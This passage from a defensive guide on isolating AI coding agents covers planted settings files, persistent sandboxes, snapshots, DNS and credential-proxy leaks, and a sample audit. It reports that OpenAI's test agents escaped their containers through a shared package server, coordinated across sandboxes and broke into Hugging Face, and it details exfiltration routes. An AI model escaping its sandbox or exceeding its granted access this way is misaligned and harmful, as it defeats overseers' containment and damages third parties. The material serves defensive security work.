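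Finding all the files to protect is harder. Cursor protected Git's settings by their location and missed settings that Git could read from elsewhere. Another finding involved the .claude folder, where Claude Code looks for hook settings, which name commands to run at certain moments. Cursor acted on those settings too. An editor's maker therefore has to protect file formats that a competitor designed, and its list of dangerous files can omit an entry, as other policies have.

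A stronger fix is to restrict the program that reads the file. Cohen and colleagues suggest running editor extensions and other helpers under the agent's own sandbox policy where possible, so that a planted command would gain no new rights. This can break extensions that need the network or tools stored elsewhere on the computer.

Neither repair covers the code the user asked for. If an agent writes a program and the user runs it in an ordinary terminal, the program gets all the user's rights. The user has to run it in a sandbox too, or read it first.

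### Reviewing changes before they reach the host

Some tools keep an agent's changes out of the real project until the user has reviewed them, so an editor on the host can't act on a planted file before then. Stacklok's *Your AI agent doesn’t deserve root access* describes the company's own tool, brood-box, which gives the agent a disposable Linux environment in a microVM and has the user review every change at the end of the session.

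The reviewer also has an easier task than the project owner in IBM's test, because the work is finished and the files can be read. But the user can't watch the changes appear in the editor or test them there while the agent works. Reading a large change also takes time, and one harmful line in a settings file is easy to overlook among hundreds of harmless ones.

The review has to include every file that will cross. An ordinary Git comparison leaves out Git's own settings and any files the project tells Git to ignore, which often include the project's Python environment. Two of the Cursor findings involved such files. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording whether the user, the downloaded project or the agent created each file. A reviewer could then start with the settings files the agent added.

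### Running the agent on another machine

When Cowork runs in the cloud, its sandbox does not mount the user's disk, so even an attacker with full control of the sandbox would not find the disk there. If the session needs a local file, it sends a request through the desktop app, which allows access only to connected folders. The software also checks each request against the user's permissions.

However, Anthropic's servers process every local file that the agent opens. Anthropic says it doesn't use Team and Enterprise customers' conversation data to train Claude, but some people have a professional or contractual duty to keep documents on their own machines. A local virtual machine with a narrow share is better for them. Cloud sessions also lose access to local files whenever the desktop app is offline, and they can't run tool servers installed on the user's computer. An employer's monitoring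 software can't monitor activity inside either a cloud session or the local virtual machine.

Even when an agent runs in the cloud, it can save a settings file containing a command to a connected folder, and an editor on the user's computer may execute that command. A developer who connects a project folder to a cloud agent therefore still needs protected settings or a review step.

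## Sandboxes kept alive between tasks: Fly.io Sprites and Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Anthropic destroys a cloud sandbox when its Cowork session ends, but some hosting systems keep sandboxes alive because the next task often needs what the last one installed. Fly.io, a cloud hosting company, built Sprites for this purpose. Agent Sandbox, an open-source project from the developers of Kubernetes, can also keep an agent's workspace for as long as the operator wants.

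### Fly.io's Sprites

A Sprite is a Linux microVM that gives the user administrator rights and a 100 GB disk. Fly.io launched Sprites in January 2026 as an alternative to sandboxes that disappear after each task. sysdesign-wiki's *Fly.io — Code And Let Live* (2026) quotes the launch post's promise that Sprites "don't die until I tell them to".

A Sprite pauses after about 30 seconds without activity. According to Fly.io's *Lifecycle and Persistence*, its memory stays frozen at first, and the Sprite can resume in 100 to 500 milliseconds with every process where it left off. If it stays idle for longer, Fly.io stops the machine and discards the memory. The next start takes one to two seconds, and the old processes are gone, but the disk is unchanged.

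Creating a new Sprite also takes only a second or two, so start time is a weak reason to keep an old one. Fly.io's *The Design & Implementation of Sprites* explains that the company's earlier machines could take over a minute to create, mostly because of the customer's container image. All Sprites start from one standard image, so Fly.io can keep empty ones ready.

Reusing a sandbox mainly saves the set-up that follows starting it. In an example from tianpan.co, having the system already started saves 200 milliseconds, while installing the project's packages takes 40 seconds. On a long project, an agent may also have a test database, a running development server and half-finished work to keep. Freestyle's *Why AI sandboxes Suck* (2026) argues that nobody can predict which tools an open-ended task will need, so the agent should have a full machine that keeps its state. Freestyle sells such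 machines, as Fly.io does, but having to set everything up from scratch was also one of the complaints about sandboxes in Prasakis's informal survey.

Users also have little financial reason to delete old Sprites. At the prices in Fly.io's *Stateful sandbox environments with checkpoint & restore*, a four-hour coding session costs about $0.44, and storing 10 GB in an idle Sprite costs about 20 cents a month. Fly.io reports that its own staff have dozens of Sprites.

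### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Agent Sandbox runs on an operator's own Kubernetes servers. It gives each agent one pod (a group of containers that run together), a fixed network name and, optionally, disk volumes that survive restarts. The operator chooses the isolation separately, for instance gVisor or Kata Containers.

Kubernetes (2026) describes agents as mostly idle, with short bursts of activity, and says they should resume exactly where they left off. Operators could already support this with standard Kubernetes parts, but would need to combine three of them for every agent. Starting a new pod also takes about a second, which the developers consider too long for someone waiting on an agent.

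When an operator suspends a sandbox, Agent Sandbox deletes the pod but keeps the volumes, then attaches them to a new pod when the sandbox resumes. Suspension therefore ends background processes and discards anything the agent wrote outside the volumes. The new pod uses the sandbox's current settings, so an operator can move the sandbox to a repaired image at that point.

According to Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API*, a sandbox never expires unless the operator sets a shutdown time. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) presented that setting as a way to clean up after agents, whose behaviour can be unpredictable. But if the operator creates the sandbox directly, the default shutdown policy deletes only the running pod and keeps the sandbox's record and volumes. To delete the files too, the operator has to change the policy to "Delete".

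Agent Sandbox also offers pools of pods started in advance. Its guide to running Anthropic's managed agents on one's own servers, *Self-Hosted Sandboxes*, uses a pool to avoid persistent workspaces. Anthropic's reference design runs several long-lived workers, and all sessions on a worker share a workspace. The guide's setup gives each session its own pod and deletes it when the session ends. The pool then starts a replacement.

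Agent Sandbox supports both persistent and disposable workspaces, so an auditor has to check the settings to see which kind an operator is running.

### What one task can leave for the next

| What survives | In a Sprite | In Agent Sandbox | Possible effect on the next task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The whole disk | Files on the kept volumes | The agent reads planted instructions or runs altered code |
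| Packages | All installed packages | Packages on the kept volumes | A tampered package runs whenever the project uses it |
| Background processes | Until Fly.io drops the memory, unless set to restart | Until the operator suspends the sandbox | A hostile process watches or changes the new work |
| Credentials | Any on the disk or in frozen memory | Any on the kept volumes | New code uses an earlier login |
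| Agent memory | Notes on the disk | Notes on the kept volumes | An old injected instruction influences the agent again |

Fly.io's *Services* describes background programs that a Sprite restarts after a crash or a full stop. If a user kills one, the Sprite treats this as a crash and starts it again, so someone who finds a suspicious program has to stop or delete the service itself.

Credentials can end up on the disk without anyone deciding to save them. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* describes an application that puts an access token in the URL of a private repository. Git saves the URL in the project's settings, where any code that later runs in the sandbox can read it. Users sometimes want their logins saved. In *Sprites + Tokenizer*, a thread on Fly.io's forum, one user praises checkpoints for preserving their login, while another worries about the tokens stored in their Sprite.

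An agent's memory may be stored outside the sandbox, where destroying the sandbox won't erase it. Podala Narasimha points out that agents increasingly keep summaries or a searchable database from one session to the next, so one injected instruction can persist there.

Tasks can contaminate a persistent sandbox even without an attacker. One task may install a version of a package that breaks another task, and according to tianpan.co, such conflicts in shared environments cause failures nobody can reproduce. A test may also pass only because of a forgotten package, and the developer may not find out until the code runs elsewhere.

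Keeping a sandbox alive between tasks gives hostile code more time to attack the barrier between the sandbox and the host, and a place to save its progress, though it doesn't weaken the barrier itself. Destroying each sandbox after ten minutes would interrupt an attack as long as GPT 5.6-Cyber's 12-hour escape from QEMU, but the attacker could resume in a new sandbox if it had saved its progress elsewhere.

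### Reuse by one user and by several

When one person reuses a sandbox, the main danger is that a hostile project affects their other work. For example, a developer may open an untrusted repository on Monday and a client's private code on Tuesday. If code from the repository left a process running, that process can read the client's files. A separate sandbox for each project prevents this, even if the sandboxes are persistent.

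Reusing a sandbox across users is worse because the second user may find the first user's files even if nothing has been compromised. A malicious customer can also plant something in the sandbox without having to fool a model, so the low success rates of prompt injection don't reduce this risk.

Cloudflare calls the sandbox "the smallest unit of trust" and recommends a separate one for each user or job. Separate Linux accounts inside one sandbox don't isolate users on its platform, because every process has administrator powers. Cloudflare also tells developers to derive the sandbox's name from the caller's verified identity. If an application uses a name from a web address without checking it, one user may be able to open another's workspace.

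Assigning sandboxes from a pool requires similar care. According to its release notes, Agent Sandbox v0.4.3 fixed a bug that could cause duplicate adoption of pooled sandboxes when the controlling program was working from out-of-date information. It also added protection against adoption across namespaces, which operators often use to keep teams apart. The notes list no case of two users receiving the same sandbox, and the bug may only have given one user two sandboxes.

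There is little public evidence that reused agent sandboxes have harmed users. The closest finding comes from a test in which IBM found data from earlier runs in a commercial agent platform's storage. Podala Narasimha argues against reuse across users from general security principles, and Cloudflare's examples are hypothetical. The mechanism is simple enough to justify precautions, but nobody yet knows how often attackers use it.

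Willison (2026), in *Fly’s new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes*, identifies two uses for Sprites: a safe place for a developer's coding agent, and a service that runs untrusted code for an application. Fly.io sponsors some of his work, which he discloses. Persistence makes much more sense for the first use. An application that runs code for many customers should normally start with a clean sandbox each time, which is practical because Sprites are quick to create.

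### Fifty sessions in one sandbox

Suppose each session has an independent 1% chance of compromising a clean sandbox, and nobody cleans the sandbox afterwards. The chance that it is compromised by session 50 is 39.5%, by the same formula as for repeated injection attempts. On average, about 11 of the 50 sessions (21.8%) run in a compromised sandbox. With a fresh sandbox for each session, the average is half a session (1%).

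Rebuilding the sandbox at intervals gives results in between. The last column assumes that each set-up takes 40 seconds, as in tianpan.co's example.

| Sessions per sandbox | Chance of compromise by the last | Average share of sessions compromised | Total set-up time for 50 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 33 minutes |
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.0% | 6.7 minutes |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.3% | 3.3 minutes |
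| 50 | 39.5% | 21.8% | 40 seconds |

Going from 50 sessions to 10 removes about three-quarters of the compromised sessions and adds less than three minutes of set-up. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't require a new machine for every task.

Fresh sandboxes limit how long an attacker stays, but they don't make a first compromise less likely. Over 50 sessions, the chance that at least one is compromised is 39.5% whether sandboxes are fresh or kept alive. If the first compromised session holds a valuable password, the attacker can steal it immediately, and destroying the sandbox an hour later doesn't undo the theft.

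The 1% rate is only an example, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it. At 0.1% per session, the reused sandbox averages 2.5%, or 25 times the rate for fresh ones, compared with 22 times at 1%. When the rate is low, the multiplier is roughly half the number of sessions.

It depends much more on the assumption that nobody cleans the sandbox. If the operator had a 50% chance of finding and removing a compromise after each session, the average would settle at about 2%, even with no rebuilds. That would require very good detection, since a careful attacker will try to make their activity look like ordinary development work.

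The benefit of fresh sandboxes also depends on whether the risk in each session is independent. If the hostile instructions are in the project's own files, every fresh sandbox that opens the project faces the same attack. In the extreme case, where 1% of projects compromise every session and the rest never do, 1% of sessions run compromised whether or not the sandboxes are persistent, as long as each project has its own. Fresh sandboxes help most when an attack comes from something the user encounters once, such as a web page.

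### Clean snapshots, late snapshots and copies

A snapshot is a saved state that an operator can restore. Fly.io calls its version a checkpoint. It saves the files a user has added or changed since the Sprite began, but not the Sprite's memory. Fly.io's *Checkpoints* recommends taking one before a risky step such as a package upgrade. The agent can take checkpoints itself, and the copy of Claude Code that Fly.io installs in each Sprite takes them often without being asked.

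Suppose a developer saves a clean checkpoint on Monday, a hostile package compromises the Sprite on Wednesday, and the developer saves another checkpoint on Thursday. Restoring Monday's checkpoint removes the package but also undoes every other change to the disk since then, including good work the developer hasn't saved elsewhere. If the developer restores Thursday's checkpoint instead, the package comes back, along with any hostile service saved on the disk, because a Sprite restarts its services after a restore.

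It is hard to know when a compromise began, and therefore which checkpoints are clean. Fly.io makes the last five checkpoints readable inside the Sprite, so users can compare files before choosing one. It also takes automatic checkpoints but deletes older ones over time, so the last clean one may be gone before anyone notices the compromise. It is therefore safer to keep a checkpoint from before the first untrusted task.

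Checkpoints protect better against an agent's mistakes than against an attacker. Code inside a Sprite can create and restore them, so hostile code can save a compromised state under a label that makes it look safe. Fly.io's storage and checkpoint software also runs inside the virtual machine, where a container separates the user's code from it. This makes the software easier to update, but code that escapes the container could interfere with it.

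Even an accident can make rollback impossible. In the forum thread *Sprites become unusable when agents checkpoint*, a user reports having to destroy a Sprite because they could no longer list or restore its checkpoints. One report doesn't show how common this is, but it is a good reason to keep a copy of important work outside the Sprite. Fly.io tells users to keep code in Git.

Restoring a clean snapshot changes nothing outside the sandbox. An attacker keeps any files or tokens they have already taken, and any malicious change the agent pushed to GitHub stays there. The user still has to replace the tokens and check the outside systems.

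Snapshots that include memory, such as gVisor's, can contain secrets that were never on the disk. Spring's *JVM Checkpoint Restore*, which covers saving and restoring running Java programs, warns developers to assume that any value the program has handled will be in the saved files. A memory snapshot therefore needs the same protection as the passwords it may contain.

Two sandboxes started from the same memory snapshot can also generate the same encryption keys. A random-number generator calculates each result from an internal state, and both copies start with the same state. According to tianpan.co, the copies may also share machine identifiers and the state of encrypted connections. Hosting platforms deal with this by giving each copy new random data after the restore, and operators who build their own snapshot system have to do the same.

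A disk-only snapshot doesn't copy the generator's memory, but it still copies any keys and tokens in the files. Fly.io's *Checkpoints API* suggests using checkpoints to share known-good states across a team. This saves teammates from repeating the same set-up, but whoever makes the checkpoint should do so before logging in to anything or running untrusted code.

### Keeping useful state without keeping the whole machine

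tianpan.co claims that nobody serious still argues against a separate, disposable sandbox for each task. Fly.io and Freestyle plainly do. But Freestyle's own way of working shows that the choice isn't all or nothing. To develop its website, it prepares a virtual machine with the tools and code installed, takes a snapshot, and restores that snapshot for each new workspace. The developer skips the set-up, and the new workspace inherits nothing from earlier tasks.

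This is probably the best starting point for most coding agents, because it removes the main reason for reuse. The operator has to rebuild the snapshot when the project's packages change, and should build it from trusted sources, not from a workspace that an agent has used. tianpan.co warns that a project with many different setups needs many snapshots, and that some are used too rarely to be worth preparing.

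Rebuilding a sandbox from a written definition is slower than keeping one alive, but it makes the setup easier to inspect. Agentic Software Engineering's *Sandboxing* describes development containers that the software recreates from a configuration file at each start, which means reinstalling tools. If that file is in the project folder, the agent may be able to edit it and influence the next container. Reviewers should check changes to it as they would for any other settings file that runs commands.

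A fresh machine can also receive selected files from the previous one. Agent Sandbox's guide describes saving only the finished outputs, and Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage* describes a read-only template folder with separate writable space. Packages, processes and logins then start clean. The selected files can still contain planted instructions, so the operator should carry over only what the next task needs.

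Each pod in the guide's setup starts before it is assigned a session, so the guide mounts the output storage at a fixed location and later adds a link to the session's own folder. The link directs the agent's output to that folder but doesn't block access to anything else. If the mounted storage contains other sessions' folders, hostile code may be able to read or change them unless the operator also restricts access in the storage system.

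For long projects that need a persistent workspace, an expiry date limits how long a compromise can last and how long the workspace goes without updates. When an operator changes the template behind an Agent Sandbox pool, Agent Sandbox can replace pods that are still waiting, but it never replaces one that a user has claimed.

Inactivity alone is a poor reason to delete a sandbox, because an agent waiting for a model's answer can look abandoned. tianpan.co recommends suspending an inactive sandbox first, so that a mistake causes only a short delay. Suspension keeps the files, so the operator also needs to set a date for deleting the disk.

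A persistent workspace is easiest to justify when one developer uses it for one project, keeps a clean snapshot from the beginning, and saves the code elsewhere. It may also help after an attack, because the disk still holds evidence that a disposable sandbox would have destroyed. Operators who use disposable sandboxes should send logs to another system before deleting each sandbox.

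## Network and credential leaks around sandboxes: Amazon, Docker and OpenAI

An operator can avoid all four anti-patterns and still lose data, because code in a fresh microVM may be able to reach the network and use a password or token.

Three cases of leaks around sandboxes became public in 2026. At Amazon and Docker, the microVM worked as designed, but data or keys could leave by another route. OpenAI's case is less clear-cut because it ran its tests in containers. Its agents reached the internet through a service they had permission to use.

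### What an egress allowlist controls

Egress is network traffic that leaves a sandbox. An egress allowlist names the destinations that code in the sandbox may contact. A program blocks all other egress, and it runs outside the sandbox so that the code can't switch it off.

@IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃* describes how Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for running coding agents in microVMs, filters network traffic. A proxy on the host checks web requests against the rules. Other TCP connections, such as remote logins, need a rule that names the address and port. The product blocks all UDP and ICMP traffic.

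### Amazon: name lookups from a mode with "no external access"

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS service for running agents. Its Code Interpreter runs model-written code in Firecracker microVMs, and customers choose one of three network modes. Public mode has full internet access. Sandbox mode is for code that needs only S3, Amazon's file storage service. VPC mode puts the interpreter in a private network whose rules the customer sets.

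AWS advertised Sandbox mode as offering "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026), which sells access-control software, found that code in this mode could still look up public domain names. A lookup can reach a server run by the domain's owner and return that server's answer, so it can carry a little data each way even if the code can't open an ordinary connection.

BeyondTrust's researchers used lookups to control an interpreter from outside and copy files from S3. They attacked their own account, which held invented data. A real attacker would first have to get hostile code into the interpreter, for instance through prompt injection or one of the more than 270 third-party packages that come with it.

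The damage depended on the interpreter's role, which is the set of AWS permissions its code can use. A default role in AWS's starter toolkit let the interpreter read every S3 bucket in the customer's account and gave it full access to the customer's DynamoDB databases and stored secrets, even if the customer only wanted to analyse one spreadsheet.

BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it within weeks "due to other factors", and decided in December to change the documentation instead. AWS said publicly that the service was operating as expected, because the code needs name lookups to use S3. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the channel on 15 April.

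S3 does need name lookups, as AWS said, but a resolver (the server that answers lookups) could have answered only for the names that S3 uses. Customers could get this control in VPC mode, with more work. The new documentation helped customers who were choosing a mode, but not those who had already chosen Sandbox mode and didn't read the documentation again.

Docker made the same omission. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), Docker Sandboxes applied its allowlist to web traffic but forwarded DNS lookups for any name. The OpenAI agent in the case Ghosh cites used a similar gap to reach an outside chatbot through DNS. Since three large companies overlooked DNS lookups, smaller operators probably do too.

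A sandbox can also lose a correct network rule after a restart. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), Docker Sandboxes blocked ICMP when it created a sandbox's network but didn't restore the block after Docker's background service restarted. A sandbox that survived the restart could then send ICMP traffic to any address.

### Docker: an approved key sent to an unapproved server

Docker promises that a developer's real keys never enter the sandbox. The developer stores a key on the host, and the agent sends its requests with a placeholder. A proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the key as each request leaves. Anthropic's git proxy for Claude Code follows the same principle.

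In Docker Sandboxes, a kit specifies which destinations should receive the key from the proxy. A kit is a packaged agent configuration that a third party may have written. Version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, added an approval step. When a developer approved a kit's request for a key, Docker recorded the approved service, such as Anthropic, and the approved domains.

Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at Endor Labs, found that the proxy never checked those domains. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), the proxy checked only whether an approval existed for the service, then sent the key to whatever server the current version of the kit named. A kit's author, or someone who had taken over the author's account, could get an honest version approved and then name a different server in an update.

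Kennedy tested this with a dummy Anthropic key and a server on his own machine. The developer would have seen no new prompt, and the approval remained after Kennedy deleted the sandbox. The log showed an ordinary permitted connection and did not indicate that the proxy had attached a key. The key went straight from the host to the wrong server, so Docker had technically kept its promise that keys never enter the sandbox.

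A malicious update could also add its own server to the sandbox's network allowlist without a prompt, so the allowlist offered no further protection against such an update.

The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected 13 built-in services, including OpenAI and GitHub, though Kennedy tested only one. The Hacker News reports no known attacks. On the newest severity scale, Kennedy rates the flaw 6.9 out of 10 and Docker rates it 5.6. They disagree about whether harm to the account behind a stolen key should count, and that account is most of what a developer has to lose. Sandboxes on the same machine also share keys by default, so one theft exposes the key they all use.

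Docker released a fix in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* explains that the proxy now sends a key only to destinations the developer has approved, and treats an approval that lists no destinations as missing. Operators can also pin each kit to a reviewed version, so that an update can't take effect unnoticed.

### What keeping keys outside the sandbox achieves

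Despite Docker's flaw, API keys are still better kept outside the sandbox. In April 2026 Daytona (2026), which provides sandboxes for agents, told customers to replace API keys that code running with administrator rights inside its sandboxes could have obtained, and told affected customers not to treat this as merely a precaution. With a proxy, the same code would have found only a placeholder instead of the keys.

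However, code that can't read a key may still be able to use it. Docker Sandboxes keeps the developer's SSH keys on the host but lets an agent use them for tasks such as uploading code. As @IT reports, Docker acknowledges that hostile code can also use them for as long as the sandbox runs. The network rules then determine which machines that code can log in to.

A proxy can further limit what the code does with the key by checking the request as well as the destination, as Anthropic's git proxy does. If a proxy checks only the destination, the code can do anything there that the key allows.

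A stolen key can do only what its permissions allow. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which two Stony Brook University researchers hid decoy keys in 300 public Docker images. In the first round, the median time before someone used an AWS key was 51 seconds. Attackers emptied the accounts behind unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys, but made no chargeable requests with the restricted ones.

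A key stolen from a private sandbox might not be used as quickly as one leaked on a public image site, which bots watch constantly. But the thief already has it, and Docker's log would have given the owner no reason to cancel it. An operator should therefore give each agent a separate key with few permissions and a low spending limit, rather than rely on cancelling a powerful key in time.

### OpenAI: a package server shared by isolated agents

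In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's incident report says the intended boundary was a separate container for each run, with no direct internet access. Agents installed software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran inside its research network. OpenAI chose this arrangement to reduce direct contact with outside sites and make installation more reliable.

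The server had internet access, and agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet through it. Many sandboxes also used the same credential for the server and could write to it, so agents in separate sandboxes could communicate through it without exploiting a software flaw.

The agents were looking for answers to their test tasks, and some concluded that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of its production systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the channel and 700 of them joined the attack. Willison notes that METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files.

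Putting a microVM around each agent would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching the internet through Artifactory. Some had already done so in May, weeks before two other agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their containers on 9 July. Stronger isolation from the host might have prevented those takeovers. After its takeover, one of the two agents tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it got out through Artifactory.

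In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents using the shared channel and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the server, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and restricted the requests that agents could make. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents began getting out by another route the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings. In July, OpenAI did repair the flaws it knew about, but it kept the connection.

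A package server with no internet access would have closed the first path. A separate system could fetch and check packages, then copy them to the server. Read-only access for the agents would have closed the second path, unless an agent found a flaw that let it write. Giving each agent its own credentials would have made misuse easier to trace and stop, but agents could still exchange files if they could write to the same place.

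OpenAI suggests that the models' reduced safeguards also contributed. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software it uses in its products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but with enough runs some agents would still try. Companies also have to remove some safeguards to measure a model's most dangerous capabilities, so they rely most on the network boundary during those tests.

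### Why a permitted service extends a sandbox's reach

A network rule that allows a sandbox to contact one server can also expose other machines. If code in the sandbox can get that server to act for it, the code can reach any machine the server can contact. The same applies to each further machine that the code can control or get to forward a request. OpenAI calls these routes "transitive paths". They are the network version of the confused deputy in Pillar Security's findings.

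Some services extend a sandbox's reach while working as designed, as AWS's resolver did by forwarding lookups and Docker's proxy did by attaching keys. Others do so only after an attack, as Artifactory did when it became a way out to the internet. An operator should plan for both cases. The second is worse because an attacker who controls a service can use all its connections and credentials, including those that sandboxes never needed.

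For normal use, Docker's *17,600 Actions*, a post prompted by the Hugging Face incident, recommends giving agents the narrowest interface that does the job, limiting access by task and destination, and watching permitted services for unusual behaviour. For example, a package server might accept only requests to download a named package. NVIDIA says its OpenShell software also ties each destination to a particular program, so giving one tool access to a site doesn't give it to everything else in the sandbox. Hostile code may still be able to run the permitted program.

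A narrow interface can have flaws, so the service needs its own boundary. OpenAI now plans two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines, with firewalls that neither the code nor a compromised service can change. If an attacker takes over a package server behind such a firewall, the server still can't reach the internet. OpenAI's DNS case became public in September, after the company published this plan, which suggests that finding every path in a large network is hard.

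An allowlist rule that permits all of GitHub or a cloud storage service may let hostile code send files to an attacker's account there, because many customers' accounts share the same few domain names. To prevent this, the proxy has to check the account, repository or storage bucket as well as the domain. Docker warns, according to @IT, that a default-deny policy with a long allowlist is closer to default-allow than it looks.

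These restrictions slow work down and make it less flexible. Someone has to add new packages to a server that can't fetch them, and an agent on an open-ended task may need a package that nobody anticipated. OpenAI still allows some research work to use a cached internet service, case by case. BeyondTrust likewise notes that S3 access from Sandbox mode was a key requirement for AWS's customers.

An operator who can't restrict network access much can keep private data out of the connected sandbox. One sandbox can search the web and install packages without holding private files or valuable keys, while another works on the private files with no outside connection. Anything the first passes to the second may still contain planted instructions, but the second can't send what it reads outside. This protects the user's data but not other people's systems. OpenAI's agents found their Hugging Face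 credentials on the public internet, so they could have attacked Hugging Face even from a sandbox that held no private data, as long as it had an open connection.

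## How a security audit finds these faults: a worked example

The system audited in this example is an invented assistant that answers business customers' questions about spreadsheets they upload. A language model writes Python to work out the answers, and a prompt forbids it to write harmful code. Small jobs run in Docker containers that can reach the container daemon, so that a job can start a helper container to draw charts. Each customer's workspace lasts 30 days. Large jobs run in QEMU virtual machines with the default devices.

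The auditor asks for the source code, a diagram of the infrastructure and a running copy of the service with made-up customers and data. The copy needs the same settings as the live service. If the engineers who prepare it leave out the chart helper, the auditor will miss the most serious fault.

### Where generated code runs

The developers name two places, the job containers and the virtual machines. To check this, the auditor searches the source code for anything that starts a program, a container or a virtual machine, and records every process that starts on the copy's servers during a day of ordinary tasks. A process that matches nothing on the list points to a place the developers forgot.

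In the example, the auditor finds three more places where code runs. Scheduled reports rerun saved programs every morning. A support page lets staff rerun a customer's program in a container that also holds a database password. Installing a package runs set-up scripts that the package's author wrote. The prompt offers little protection in any of these places, because the model doesn't review the code before it runs. IBM's testers found a debugging feature much like the support page.

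The auditor then notes who can influence the code in each place. Eykholt and colleagues distinguished people who could only open an issue on GitHub from project owners, who could also put a script in the project and tell the assistant to run it. For the invented assistant, the list includes customers, anyone who sends a customer a spreadsheet, package authors and support staff.

### What enforces each safety claim

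The auditor collects the company's safety claims from its contracts, sales pages and internal documents, and asks what would enforce each one if the model were hostile.

The statement "The assistant never runs harmful code" depends entirely on the model, so nothing enforces it. Trying a few hostile prompts isn't enough to test it. Anthropic reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time in one benchmark. At that rate, an auditor who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of seeing them all fail, and could wrongly conclude that the prompt was a barrier.

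The auditor finds that the claim "Code can't contact outside servers" depends on programs following a setting that routes their traffic through a proxy. Ordinary programs follow it, but a hostile one can ignore it and connect directly.

The claim that customers can't see each other's files relies on the container's separate file tree. That separation offers some protection unless code can send commands to the daemon, because such code can have the daemon start a new container with any of the host's folders mounted in it.

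"Large jobs run on a separate machine" is the strongest of the four claims. KVM and QEMU enforce it whatever the model does, unless code in the guest can exploit a flaw in one of them.

Some companies also say that a customer approves anything risky. The auditor should find out how long an approval lasts. NVIDIA recommends asking for approval every time an agent tries to do something that would break its isolation, and considers it inadequate to ask once and apply that approval to all later runs.

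### Reading the configuration

The daemon fault is easy to find. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes checklists of secure settings called benchmarks, and Tenable's *5.32 Ensure that the Docker socket is not mounted inside any containers* reproduces the relevant item from the Docker benchmark. The socket is the file through which programs send commands to the daemon.

Datadog's *Containers should not mount the Docker socket docker.sock inside them* includes the benchmark's check, which lists the mounts of every container, running or stopped, and searches the list for the socket's name. The check changes nothing on the system, but it misses containers that no longer exist, and the assistant deletes each job's container as soon as the job ends, often after a few seconds. The check would also miss a container that mounts the whole folder containing the socket or reaches the daemon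 over the network. The auditor therefore also reads the code that starts the jobs.

The items in the same part of the benchmark also include privileged containers, unnecessary kernel capabilities and sensitive host folders, according to Wazuh, which makes security monitoring software. On Kubernetes, an auditor can read many of the equivalent settings in one file. Podala Narasimha's sample sandbox runs on gVisor as an ordinary user with a read-only file system. It has no kernel capabilities or token for the Kubernetes server, and its memory and processor time are limited.

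For the workspaces, the auditor finds the rule that deletes them after 30 days, then checks the age of the oldest workspace in storage in case the deletion job has been failing. For shared folders, the auditor checks whether the sandbox restricts reading as well as writing. Cohen and Fogel (2026) point out in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* that an agent with full read access can print a password file into its own output, even if it can't change any files.

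A configuration can also be valid and still not do what its owner wanted. OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Eykholt and colleagues examined, has permission rules for the whole system and for each agent, session and tool, and it isn't obvious which rule takes priority. An automated check can confirm that such rules are well formed, but the auditor has to interview the operator to learn which actions the rules were meant to allow.

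### Devices, versions and patch delays

QEMU adds several devices by default, so the auditor takes the device list from a running machine instead of relying on the start-up script. A large job needs a disk, a network card and a way to receive commands. The machine in the example also has a display adapter, floppy and CD drives, and serial and parallel ports. Its network card uses libslirp, the library involved in both successful QEMU escapes that Trail of Bits reported.

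The auditor then records the versions of QEMU, libslirp and the host's kernel, which includes KVM. For each recent security fix, the auditor counts how many days the hosts took to start running it. Installing a new kernel usually isn't enough, since the old one stays in use until the host restarts.

The Linux developers accepted the fix for Januscape, the KVM flaw, on 19 June 2026, and Debian released it for its newer versions 16 days later. If the invented company's hosts started running it on 2 August, the company added 28 of the 44 days of delay. Faster updates could have removed most of those 28 days. To shorten the other 16, the company would have needed a Linux distribution that releases fixes sooner or a temporary measure such as turning off nested virtualization.

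### Harmless tests

For most tests, the auditor replaces the model with a stand-in that always returns a fixed program, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model refuses. NVIDIA's red team did this with hostile code, but a harmless program can test the same boundary.

The prompt forbids outside connections. To test whether anything else blocks them, the auditor has the stand-in return a program that sends a random word to the auditor's own server. If the word arrives, nothing else was blocking them.

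The program tests access to the daemon by opening the socket and closing it without sending a command. Anyone who can use the socket can start another container and read a host file, so the auditor doesn't need to do either.

To test the workspaces, the auditor creates two made-up customers. A session for the first customer writes a marker file containing random text, installs a harmless test package and starts a process that only waits. After that session ends, the auditor looks for all three in the first customer's next session and in a session for the second customer. The auditor finds the file and the package in the first customer's session, but not the process, and finds none of the three in the second customer's.

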